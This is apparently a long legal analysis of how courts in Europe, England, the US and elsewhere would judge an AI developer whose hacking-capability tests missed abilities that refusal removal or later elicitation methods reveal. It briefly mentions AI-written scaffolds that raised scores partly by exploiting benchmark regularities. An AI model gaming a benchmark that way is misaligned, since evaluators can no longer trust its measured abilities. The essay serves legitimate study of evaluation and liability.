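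In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the bottle was defective, because people expect a bottle to have no dangerous cracks, whether or not anyone can detect them. It also refused the defence, which the headnote, in HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996), limits to development risks. According to the headnote, these can lie in a product's design but not in a manufacturing fault. Burton thought this went slightly too far, because he could imagine a completely unknown kind of manufacturing fault, but he reached the same result in his own case.

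A court in Amsterdam took a different view in 1999, in a claim by a patient who had received blood containing HIV. The blood service had screened the blood, but the donor had caught the virus so recently that no test could detect it. The service put this risk at one in a million. The court found the blood defective but accepted the defence, even though the danger was known. This was a first-instance decision in another country, but it shows that the blood authorities' argument in England was at least respectable.

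A later German judgment, given by the Federal Court of Justice in February 2013, states the rule in a form that suits AI better. The court held that the general risk that comes with the chosen design must have been undiscoverable. It is not enough that the specific fault in the item that did the harm was undiscoverable. Burckhardt (2013), a commentary that reproduces the passage, adds that the court looks to objectively accessible knowledge of the danger, so the abilities of the particular manufacturer and of anyone it hired to examine the product are irrelevant. A developer therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that its outside evaluators weren't good enough to find the problem.

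### Is under-elicitation a known risk?

A developer that under-elicits resembles the blood service in what it knows. It knows that models of this kind can be good at hacking and that tests tend to miss part of their ability, which is partly why the Code requires a safety margin. But it doesn't know how good this particular model is. On Burton's reading and the 2013 German rule, that ignorance wouldn't support the defence.

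| Case | Was the general risk known? | Could a test find it? | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C in blood (England, 2001) | Yes | Not at first | Refused |
| Cracked bottle (Germany, 1995) | Yes | Not this crack | Refused |
| HIV in screened blood (Netherlands, 1999) | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Hacking ability in the example test | Yes | Yes, with step B | Probably refused |

The comparison isn't exact, because an infected bag of blood differs from the other 99 bags, while every copy of a model has the same abilities. A German lawyer would probably class a dangerous ability as a design defect, which helps the developer a little because the German court keeps the defence open for those. But a missed ability is also harder to excuse, because one good test of a model covers all the copies, whereas a bottler has to inspect every bottle.

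Whether a developer can use the defence also depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. If it were enough to know that AI models sometimes have abilities their tests missed, no AI developer could ever use the defence, and it would no longer protect the innovators for whom lawmakers wrote it. The blood case suggests a narrower description. The known defect there was infection with a particular kind of hepatitis, which doctors had recognised before they could identify the virus, rather than the general risk that blood can carry diseases. For the example test, a similar description would be that the model can break into computer networks. The developer had named that risk in its framework and had seen the model solve 30% of the tasks, so it could hardly call the risk unknown. A developer would have a stronger claim to the defence if its model caused a kind of harm that no researcher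 had thought to test for, at least the first time that harm occurred.

The victim must first show that the model was defective, however. The ability to find security holes isn't a defect in itself, since it is useful to the people who repair them. The victim would have to argue that the model was defective because it combined this ability with weak safeguards. The directive also excludes unreasonable misuse when a court assesses how safe a product should be, and the developer would argue that criminal hacking is unreasonable misuse. The victim could answer that a developer which tests for hacking expects some people to try it. Under Article 8, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the producer's liability, but that only helps once the victim has shown a defect. The misuse argument may well be more useful to the developer than the development risks defence.

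### Which directive applies to software

In the example, the developer releases the model between March and June 2026, so the 1985 directive applies. Its successor, Directive 2024/2853, covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The date matters considerably because it was never certain that the 1985 directive covered software.

Article 2 of the old directive defined products as "all movables" and added electricity. Software on a disk could pass as part of a movable object, but that is harder to say of a model that runs in a data centre and reaches users through the internet. The mention of electricity supported arguments both for and against including software, because it showed that a product need not be a solid object, but also that the drafters thought they had to name an intangible thing to include it. The Commission told the European Parliament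 in the late 1980s that the directive covered software, but its view didn't bind the courts.

The European Court of Justice never ruled directly on the point. The closest it came was a 2021 case, *KRONE*, about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have been minutes. A reader who followed the advice hurt herself. The court held that bad advice doesn't make a printed newspaper a defective product, because the advice isn't part of the paper as a physical object. A developer could argue that a model's answers are advice of the same kind. That argument would be weaker if the model broke into a network by itself, since that is not much like giving information to a reader.

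A person harmed by the model in the example would therefore have to win this argument before a court would consider the development risks defence. If they lost it, they could still sue for negligence under national law, but they would usually have to prove fault.

The new directive removes most of this doubt. Article 4 lists software as a product, and the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, include AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

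Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defence, with two changes. It now refers to the "objective" state of scientific and technical knowledge, which a recital explains as the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company itself knew. This puts the 1997 judgment into the text. The article also extends the period for which a court assesses that knowledge to include time when the product is still within the manufacturer's control. The new wording still doesn't specify whether the general risk or the particular fault must have been undiscoverable, so the blood and bottle cases remain useful.

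Countries can remove or limit the defence, and some already do. The old directive let them hold producers liable even for undiscoverable defects. In a 2000 report, the European Commission attributed this option to the countries' different legal traditions. Finland and Luxembourg abolished the defence. Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France excluded it for products derived from the human body.

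Article 18 of the new directive lets countries keep such rules. They may also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of product, and only if the rules are justified by the public interest and proportionate to it. They must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. In principle, a government could use this to make AI developers liable for abilities that nobody could have discovered.

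A directive takes effect between private parties only through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt theirs. Germany's justice ministry published a draft act in September 2025. The defence will still differ between member states once all the national acts are in force, so a developer that sells one model across the EU could lose a case in Finland on facts that would give it a defence in Germany.

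### American courts and the duty to test

American judges faced similar questions in asbestos cases, and they put more weight on what a company should have found out for itself. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed asbestosis and then a cancer of the lung's lining. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1973 under Texas law, the manufacturers argued that the danger to insulation workers wasn't foreseeable during most of those years.

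The court upheld the verdict against them. It held a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert, who must follow scientific discoveries and is presumed to know them. It also imposed a duty to test the product, which matters more for AI. The amount of research had to be "commensurate with the dangers involved", and a manufacturer couldn't wait for others to warn of them.

The duty to test fills a gap in the European defence. Article 7(e) depends on knowledge that exists and is accessible, and if no one has studied a danger, there is no such knowledge. An industry could therefore keep its liability low by doing little research, which is a concern where a handful of companies control what outsiders would need to study. Tesauro mentioned more experiments and research as ways for producers to protect themselves against foreseeable risks, but the text of the defence doesn't require them.

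New Jersey's Supreme Court took this concern further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), another asbestos case. It would not let the companies argue that the danger was scientifically unknowable when they sold their products. It reasoned that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, and that companies will do more research if they must pay for undiscovered dangers. The court also expected that trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be slow, expensive and confusing for juries.

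The rule lasted two years as a general principle. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a young woman sued the maker of an antibiotic that had discoloured her teeth when she was a small child. The same court limited *Beshada* to its own facts and held that a manufacturer is responsible only for knowledge that was reasonably "available or obtainable" at the time. But it placed the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as Article 7(e) does. "Obtainable" covers information that the company didn't have but could have acquired with reasonable work.

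California's Supreme Court set a somewhat lower standard in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known or knowable in light of the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" available at the time. One isolated opinion might satisfy Tesauro's test, but it could hardly be called generally recognised. A Californian claimant can also sue in negligence, where the court asks whether a reasonable manufacturer would have known of the danger and warned people about it.

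All of these cases concerned failures to warn. A warning helps a worker who handles asbestos or a doctor who prescribes a drug. It does little for a company whose network a stranger attacks with an AI model, because the stranger would receive the warning. The duty to test in *Borel* applies more easily to AI, since a test can lead the developer to strengthen a safeguard or delay a release. But American law has not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed.

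Legal scholars have started to apply this body of law to the most advanced models. The RAND report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concluded that developers already face considerable exposure to liability, particularly if they release models without rigorous safety procedures. It also stressed how uncertain the outcome of such cases would be.

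In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that courts should go further and treat the training and deployment of some advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether a test was good enough. Knowledge would still matter, because under the American Law Institute's restatement an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. As in the blood case, the relevant knowledge is knowledge of the general danger.

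Weil's proposal would usefully give developers a reason to look for abilities that no rule requires them to look for. But judges would have to accept a new category of dangerous activity, and American courts have been slow to add any. The older duty to test needs no new category, though someone has to prove what a proper test would have found.

### Step B as accessible knowledge

Burton's remark about company laboratories seems at first to excuse the developer. The rivals' exact procedures and results were unpublished research inside particular companies, which he proposed as the modern equivalent of Manchuria. A court that accepted this would not expect the developer to know that its rivals' tests had produced much higher scores.

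But the developer could have run step B without its rivals' files, as long as it knew that refusal training can hide an ability, which was public knowledge. The Code has referred to this kind of test since July 2025, and anyone can read it, including companies that haven't signed it. If available knowledge makes a precaution possible, Tesauro considered it irrelevant that no manufacturer in the industry takes it, and in this case two companies in the industry were already doing so.

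The developer's best reply is that the outline left out the difficult part. Removing refusals without damaging the model's other abilities may take know-how, and perhaps the rivals scored so high only by using techniques they had kept secret. If so, testing based on accessible knowledge would have produced a score between 30% and 55%, possibly below the threshold. The argument is reasonable, but under Article 7(e) the developer would have to prove it. It would need evidence, presumably from experts, that a competent team working from public information in March 2026 would have missed the danger. A claimant could respond by having another team try to find the danger from the same information.

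The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on whether the model reached the company's threshold. The developer might prove that public knowledge would have raised the score only to 48%. That would explain why it released the model, but solving nearly half of a set of hacking tasks would already have shown that the danger existed.

Step B was probably accessible in the legally relevant sense. American law supports the same conclusion. The duty in *Borel* to test in proportion to the danger clearly favours the claimant, as does the word "obtainable" in *Feldman*. Under *Anderson* the developer could argue that step B was not yet the prevailing method, but the fact that refusals lower test scores was about as widely recognised as anything in the field.

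This result is stricter than under the Eder memo's criteria, where step B might not have counted because outsiders couldn't reproduce the rivals' results. The development risks defence doesn't require results to be reproducible, and even an untested opinion can put a producer on notice.

A company that keeps a testing method secret may give its competitors an excuse, because they can say that the knowledge was out of their reach. The company itself is unlikely to have that excuse. If the developer in the example had privately tried step B and seen 55%, it could hardly claim that the result was inaccessible. The European judgment doesn't say to whom knowledge must be accessible, but it would be very strange for a court to read it as protecting a company from facts in its own files.

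## Judging a past test by the knowledge of its own time

The elicitation method in step C, which would have raised the model's score from 30% to 70%, appeared only in June 2026, three months after the developer's test. A court examining the March test in 2028 will know about the method, and probably also about some harm the model has done since. English judges decided in the 1950s that such later knowledge must not count against a defendant. They have found it much harder to decide in which year a company should have acted on a danger that people came to understand gradually.

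### How a score can rise after release

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same after release unless the developer retrains it. Its measured ability can still rise when testers find better methods or use more computation on each attempt. The simplest way to use more computation is to raise the token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model may read and write before the test stops.

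The usual budget for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was once 100,000 tokens and later rose to 1 million. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 10 million tokens for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and the average score rose by 11.7 points. But they used only 12 of the problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing to scores.

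A larger token budget clearly helps models with hacking. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the gain as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

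The lower figure, 2.5 million tokens, was the limit in AISI's earlier research. In March 2026 the institute published results suggesting that hacking tests with modest limits understated what models could do. A developer that used 2.5 million tokens in February was therefore following the practice of a national testing institute, but one that did so in April would have needed to justify the choice.

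These studies compare budgets rather than dates, and anyone willing to pay could have run the larger tests earlier. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) is closer to step C, because it used AI models to write new scaffolds for an existing model, GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini did better even with a scaffold it had written itself, and better still with scaffolds from stronger models. If that holds generally, each new model could raise the measured ability of older ones. But the strongest scaffolds worked partly by exploiting regularities in the benchmark, and doing that would be of little use to a hacker.

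### The rule in Roe v Minister of Health

In October 1947 two men were left paralysed after minor operations at an English hospital. An anaesthetist had given each man a spinal injection of a drug from glass ampoules, which the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant. The judges accepted that phenol had seeped into the ampoules through cracks too fine to see. According to ICLR's *Roe v. Minister of Health and Another* (1954), the trial was in late 1953 and the appeal the following spring. By then anaesthetists knew of the danger, because a textbook had described it in 1951.

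The men lost. Lord Justice Denning thought it would have been simple to add a strong dye to the phenol, which would have shown which ampoules it had entered, but nobody had a reason to do so in 1947 because nobody had thought of invisible cracks. He said a court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", and students still learn the case by this remark, in summaries such as tutor2u's. He added that a hospital that failed to realise the danger in 1954 would be negligent.

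The dye is a useful warning about step C. A new elicitation method may be trivial, like the two settings that OpenAI changed in the puzzle games, and a judge may wonder how anyone could have missed it. Under *Roe*, the ease of a precaution doesn't matter until someone has a reason to take it.

### Fixing the year in Baker v Quantum Clothing

In *Roe*, nobody knew of the danger until a textbook described it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the employers had known of the danger, or could have found out about it, for almost two decades. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971 and spent 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels, which slightly damaged her hearing. A government code of practice from 1972 set the limit for an eight-hour day at 90 decibels. It also warned that this limit might not protect everyone, and by 1976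 an expert could estimate the remaining risk from published tables. But regulations requiring employers to offer ear protectors at 85 decibels didn't take effect until 1 January 1990.

Everyone in the case accepted the test from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). Under that test, a reasonable employer may follow a recognised practice unless it is "clearly bad". Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep "reasonably abreast of it" and not be too slow to apply it. An employer with "greater than average knowledge of the risks" may have to take more than average precautions. In *Stokes*, a widow sued after her husband died of a cancer caused by oil at his workplace, and the factory's doctor had known of the cancer risk.

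The judges agreed on the test but not on the dates from which employers were negligent:

| Employer | Trial judge | Court of Appeal | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy Warwick, a small firm | January 1990 | January 1988 | January 1990 |
| Quantum, for Mrs Baker's employer | January 1990 | Late 1983 | January 1990 |
| Courtaulds and Pretty Polly | Start of 1985 | Late 1983 | Start of 1985 |

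The trial judge held that an average employer could rely on the code until the terms of a new European directive became generally known, during a consultation that ran from 1987 to mid-1988. He then allowed two years to organise protection, but the Court of Appeal thought six to nine months was enough. Under a separate duty in the Factories Act, the Court of Appeal set the date for Mrs Baker's employer at January 1978, twelve years earlier than the trial judge had on the same documents, and awarded her two-thirds of £5,000. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's dates by three votes to two, so she received nothing.

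The trial judge set an earlier date for Courtaulds and Pretty Polly because of their own internal documents. Courtaulds set up a noise committee at the end of 1982, and within months its lawyers and medical officer were recommending ear protectors for workers in noise between 85 and 90 decibels. In December 1982 a department at Pretty Polly wrote that a company wanting no risk should allow no more than 80 decibels. The judge concluded that both companies understood the danger by the beginning of 1983, and he added the same two years.

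Lord Mance thought this unfair. He wrote that the two companies had discovered nothing new and had only taken published information more seriously than others did. In his view, holding them liable meant blaming them for "ploughing a lone furrow" but not ploughing it deeply enough. He would have accepted an earlier date if their extra resources had produced new knowledge. Lord Dyson disagreed because he thought a company that had concluded the official limit was no longer acceptable had to act on that conclusion. Lord Mance had no majority on this point, so the earlier date stood.

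### A laboratory that knows more than its rivals

Their disagreement matters for AI companies, which don't all know the same things. Suppose a developer's engineers had tried a larger budget on a few tasks and seen the score still rising when the money ran out. Either judge would treat this as new knowledge and say the developer's duty began earlier. Suppose instead that a member of the safety team had read the same papers as everyone else and written a memo arguing that ten days was too short. Lord Mance would probably have ignored the memo, but Lord Dyson could have treated it as decisive if the company had accepted its conclusion.

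One objection to the rule is that it rewards companies for not looking. The trial judge in *Baker* admitted that it was unattractive to treat firms with medical officers worse than "those who wallow in relative ignorance". The duty to keep abreast of developing knowledge limits this problem, and should do so more for AI developers than for knitting firms. There was no evidence that anyone at Guy Warwick, which had fewer than 400 employees, had heard of the 1972 code. A court is unlikely to believe that a company training one of the world's most advanced models was similarly unaware.

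Official guidance may also protect an AI developer less than it protected the knitting firms. Lord Dyson listed situations in which following a code is no defence, such as when lobbying has weakened the code or when it has fallen behind technology and science. The 1972 limit lasted because the science hardly changed for more than a decade. A testing guideline for AI could be out of date within months.

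The two years of grace don't suit AI testing well either. Employers needed them to survey workshops, buy equipment and persuade staff to wear it. Lord Mance would have allowed Courtaulds at most nine months, because it had already surveyed its factories. A developer with a working test can usually repeat it in weeks.

### What experiments found about hindsight

*Roe* and *Baker* require judges to put themselves back in an earlier year, and there is good evidence that people do this badly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings, and asked how likely each ending was on the facts in the account. Students who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Telling students a false ending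 had a similar effect. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an ending to guess what students without that information had answered, and they still guessed too high. A court has a similar task when it estimates what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a legal decision. One group watched a hearing on whether a city should pay staff to look after a bridge in winter, to guard against flood damage. A second group saw the same expert evidence in a trial held after the flood. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the first group wanted the city to hire the staff, while 56.9% of the second said it should have done so.

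A third group also saw the trial, but with a warning about hindsight from the judge at the end. The warning made no significant difference. This is discouraging, because a reminder like Denning's is a defendant's main protection.

Professional judges do little better. In a study published in 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 US federal magistrate judges a description of a case that had gone to appeal. They told each judge one of three outcomes and asked which of the three had been the most likely. The judges tended to pick the one they had just read. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a German study from 2016 that found the same bias when judges assessed negligence. But when the three American researchers later asked judges about police searches, the judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew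 that the police had found something. The detailed rules that govern such searches may have helped.

Ignoring outcomes completely would also be wrong. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats an outcome as possible evidence about the decision that preceded it, and criticises American courts for handling the question in a "scattershot fashion". If a developer puts the risk of a serious incident at one in a million and the incident happens within a month, the estimate was probably wrong, though not necessarily careless. Similarly, a 70% score in June proves that the model already had the ability in March, but even a good tester might not have been able to find it then.

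### Duties that continue after release

The rule against hindsight protects a decision made on a certain date. It protects a developer less if the law requires it to keep checking, because its conduct in each later month is then judged by the knowledge of that month.

German courts have long required manufacturers to watch how their products behave in use. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to accessories from other companies, in a case about a Honda motorcycle with a handlebar fairing that Honda hadn't made. A scaffold written by an outside programmer is similar to such an accessory. If it became widely known that a popular scaffold made a model much better at hacking, a German court could well expect the model's developer to have noticed.

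In the United States, the *Restatement (Third)* requires a seller to warn people after the sale if a reasonable person would do so. The court considers how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify the people in danger, and whether a warning could reach them and be useful. These conditions suit a car maker with a list of owners. An AI developer can't list a hacker's future victims, but if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict what the model will help with, which is more effective than a warning.

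The new product liability directive covers the manufacturer's continuing influence in more detail. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, this defence fails if the cause was an update, or the lack of one, within the manufacturer's control. The European Union's definition of control includes "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through a third party. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has that ability. The definition only mentions supplying updates, so it also seems to cover a developer that lets people download the weights, even if it can't make anyone install an update.

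The new directive also applies this period of control to the development risks defence, so a testing method that appears after release can defeat that defence.

The Code requires something similar even if no harm has occurred. Signatories must keep assessing a model throughout its life, with lighter tests at set points and monitoring after release. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. One example the Code gives of such grounds is a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods, which is almost exactly step C.

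SB 53 is weaker here because it requires developers to review their frameworks every year but doesn't expressly require them to retest an unchanged model when methods improve. Much therefore depends on what each company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 0% for how often it commits to repeat its evaluations as computing power grows. It gives the same company 25% for how it allows for improvements after training, because the company acknowledged the uncertainty but didn't say how large a safety buffer it kept.

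### Later improvements as evidence

A developer that retests and strengthens its safeguards after an incident may worry that a claimant will present this as an admission. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits this. If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, the claimant can't use it to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The usual justification is that companies might otherwise put off repairs.

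The protection has several gaps. A court may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. A developer that insists it couldn't have tested better in March might therefore lose the protection. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury, so it doesn't exclude evidence of improvements made between the release and the break-in. Most federal courts don't apply it to measures taken by third parties, so a claimant could show that rivals had adopted the new method.

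Several courts also distinguish an investigation from the repair that follows it. On that view, a jury could hear that a retest produced 70%, even if it couldn't hear about the safeguard the developer then added. California's state courts have their own rule, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the section doesn't apply to strict product liability. Both rules assume an injury or similar event, so they fit badly when the Attorney General sues over a broken promise to test and nobody has been hurt.

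### Step C in March and after June

*Roe* protects the developer on the date of release, so the method's later success doesn't show that the March test was careless. The result would change if the developer's own researchers had already invented the method or had a working draft of it. *Stokes* would then require the developer to act on its greater than average knowledge, whatever its rivals knew.

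A claimant could also argue that the developer knew methods improve, even if it didn't know of this one, and was at fault for leaving too small a margin between the 30% score and the 50% threshold. This argument would be strong against a developer that had released a model at 45%. Here the margin was 20 points, well above the average gain from ten times the budget on FrontierMath, and few people would have expected a single method to add 40 points. An expert for the claimant might reply that a larger budget alone had lengthened one model's time horizon sixfold in AISI's hacking tests. The developer should probably win this point, but not easily.

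Publication in June increased the danger as well as the knowledge, because attackers could now read about the method too. From then on, the developer was making a new decision each month it kept offering the model based on the March result, and a court would judge each decision by what people knew that month. The developer would need some time to react, but given the Code's 20 business days as a guide, it seems fair to expect a retest by August. If the developer had signed the Code, it would very probably have had to update its Model Report as well.

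The date of the harm could therefore decide the case. A company that suffered a break-in in May has no good claim based on step C and would have to rely on steps A and B, which were possible in March. A company that suffered one in October has a much better claim, if it can show that a prompt retest would have led to safeguards that would have stopped the attacker. The new directive wouldn't help either company, because the developer released the model before December. If the developer had let people download the model, it couldn't recall the copies, and by October it might have been able to offer only a warning.

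### Records that would settle the question

In *Baker* the dates came largely from committee papers and memos, and the gaps in the record mattered too. A witness thought that Mrs Baker's employer's group had written a safety policy in about 1977, but that someone had probably destroyed it when the company folded. For a capability test, the most useful records would be:

- the complete transcripts, with the token budget, the settings and the version of the scaffold;
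- scores at several budgets, which show whether the model was still improving when the test stopped;
- a dated list of the methods that the team considered, with its reasons for leaving some out;
- the results of informal trials, including any that worried the staff;
- a forecast, written before release, of how much better methods might add;
- a preserved copy of the model and the tools.

The preserved copy would let an expert repeat the March test with the original methods, then add steps A and B to measure their effect. The forecast would help counter hindsight bias, because a court could read what the developer expected instead of imagining it.

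Copies that someone outside the company received at the time are more convincing, since the developer can't have changed them later. A Model Report held by the AI Office would serve this purpose. Detailed records can also hurt the developer, as they hurt Courtaulds. But without them, a judge would have to guess what a careful tester knew in March 2026, and the experiments suggest that the judge would overestimate it.

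## How much effort a promise of best efforts requires

The developer in the example test could have taken steps A and B in March 2026, and a court would probably expect it to have known about both. But it may still have done enough if it only had to make a moderate effort. Businesses often promise to try for something they can't guarantee, such as planning permission or the approval of a new drug. Their contracts use phrases like "best efforts", "reasonable efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts", and commercial courts have long experience of deciding how much effort each one requires.

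### Best endeavours in England

English lawyers usually write "endeavours" where Americans write "efforts". In the classic case, from 1911, the Great Central Railway had to use its best endeavours to develop traffic on the line of a smaller company, the Sheffield District Railway. The judge said that the Great Central must, broadly speaking, "leave no stone unturned", and that second-best endeavours were not enough. He also set two limits that lawyers quote less often. The company didn't have to hand over any fixed share of its trade or spend more than was reasonable.

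In *IBM v Rockware Glass* (1980), IBM had agreed to buy land if it could get planning permission, and had promised to use its best endeavours to get that permission. The Court of Appeal held that this included appealing to the minister if permission was refused. IBM had to do what a prudent and determined owner would do, acting in its own interests and wanting the permission. This imaginary owner is a helpful standard for AI capability testing because he wants to succeed, as an attacker would, whereas a developer may be hoping for a low hacking score.

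*Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007) concerned a promise, made in the sale of a chemicals business, to use "reasonable endeavours" to transfer an energy contract to the buyer. The judge thought that reasonable endeavours probably required a party to take only one reasonable course, while best endeavours probably required it to take all of them. On that view, a developer with two reasonable steps available could choose one if it had promised reasonable endeavours, but would have to take both if it had promised best endeavours. The buyer lost even under the lower standard because it had refused to provide a guarantee that, on the judge's reading, the contract required.

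In the leading modern case, Blackpool Airport and the airline Jet2 had signed a 15-year agreement in September 2005 to use their best endeavours to promote Jet2's low-cost services. For four years, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Jet2.com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2012), Jet2 flew outside the airport's normal hours, which in winter were 7 am to 9 pm. Then the airport, which was losing money, refused to handle those flights any longer. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the airport had to keep handling them, because early and late flights were essential to a low-cost airline. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012) reports that the airport couldn't escape the duty on the ground that it was unprofitable.

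According to Macfarlanes' *Using your best endeavours*, the trial judge had said that a company that promises to obtain something from a third party doesn't normally have to sacrifice its own commercial interests, but a company that promises to do something within its own control may have to. The airport controlled its opening hours. The distinction suits capability testing well because a developer likewise controls how long it tests, with which scaffold and on which version of the model.

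The duty to accept losses has limits. According to Mondaq's *What is meant by an obligation to use best endeavours*, the nature and terms of the contract determine how far a company may consider its own finances. One of the appeal judges doubted that the airport would have to keep losing money if Jet2's low-cost services could never make a profit.

The airport had argued that its promise was too vague to enforce, and one of the three appeal judges agreed. The majority held that a promise of best endeavours is usually enforceable. Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours* sets out the majority's two exceptions, which are that the goal may be too vague or that the parties may have given no criteria for judging the effort. A promise to use best efforts "to understand our models" could well fail this test. It should be enough to promise best efforts to find out how many of a given set of hacking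 tasks a model can solve, because that goal is definite and progress towards it can be measured by a score.

In May 2024 the UK Supreme Court decided *RTI v MUR Shipping*, a dispute over a contract to ship cargo for payment in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States had imposed sanctions on the parent company of the customer, RTI, making dollar payments difficult. The shipowner, MUR, relied on a clause, quoted in Lewis's *It's my charterparty and I'll cry if I want to*, that excused it from performing if an event "cannot be overcome by reasonable endeavors from the Party affected". RTI offered to pay in euros instead and, according to Hausfeld's *When push comes to shove* (2024), to bear any extra cost of converting them into dollars.

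The judges held unanimously that MUR could refuse the euros. Gatehouse Chambers' *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024) notes that MUR could do so even though the euros would have achieved the same result at no detriment to it. RPC's *Contractual interpretation of force majeure clause containing “reasonable endeavours” obligation* (2024) says the court wanted the parties to perform the contract by its terms, not just to achieve its underlying purpose. By analogy, a developer that had promised a test by outside experts would probably not keep its promise by running an automated test, even one that was just as good.

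### Canada and Australia

*Atmospheric Diving Systems v International Hard Suits* (1994) is the usual Canadian authority. In that case, a British Columbia judge drew a list of principles from earlier decisions. Under those principles, best efforts is a higher standard than reasonable efforts. It requires taking all reasonable steps in good faith, including everything "known to be usual, necessary and proper" for success, but the purpose of the particular contract limits what is required. The claimant doesn't have to prove bad faith.

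Another principle on the list covers a defendant who argues that it would have failed however hard it tried. The judge held that the defendant has to prove this, and that it is relevant to what loss the defendant caused but not to whether the defendant broke its promise. A developer therefore couldn't show that it had tried hard enough by pointing out that a better test would have led to the same decision.

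Australia's High Court required less of the party that made the promise in *Electricity Generation Corporation v Woodside Energy* (2014). A group of gas sellers had promised reasonable endeavours to supply extra gas on request. In June 2008 an explosion at another company's plant cut Western Australia's gas supply, and prices jumped. The sellers refused to supply the extra gas at the contract price and offered it at a higher one. By four votes to one, the court found no breach. The contract let the sellers consider "all relevant commercial, economic and operational matters" when deciding whether they were able to supply, and the majority read this as covering their own business interests.

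A company protected its profits in both *Woodside* and *Jet2*, but only the Australian sellers in *Woodside* won, because they, unlike the airport in *Jet2*, had negotiated wording that let them consider their business interests. The AI Act's sentence on testing contains no such wording, although the principle of proportionality may have part of the same effect.

### American doubts about a ladder of phrases

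In the best-known American case, the brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine brands in 1972 for $4 million and a royalty of 50 cents on each barrel of Ballantine it sold over the next six years. It promised to use its best efforts to promote Ballantine and keep sales high. In 1975 a new controlling shareholder cut the advertising and closed distribution centres. Falstaff's finances improved, but Ballantine's sales collapsed, and so did the royalties.

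In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a federal appeals court held that Falstaff broke its promise of best efforts by putting its own profit first without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales, though the promise didn't require it to spend itself into bankruptcy. The claimant only had to show that Falstaff didn't care about Ballantine's sales, and didn't have to list what Falstaff should have done. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster. An AI regulator would benefit from a similar shift in the burden of proof, because the developer knows far better than any outsider what other tests it could have run.

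American business lawyers often rank the phrases by how much effort they require. A well-known ranking from an American Bar Association committee puts "best efforts" at the top, followed by "reasonable best efforts", "reasonable efforts", "commercially reasonable efforts" and "good faith efforts". Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have found little support for such a ranking in the case law.

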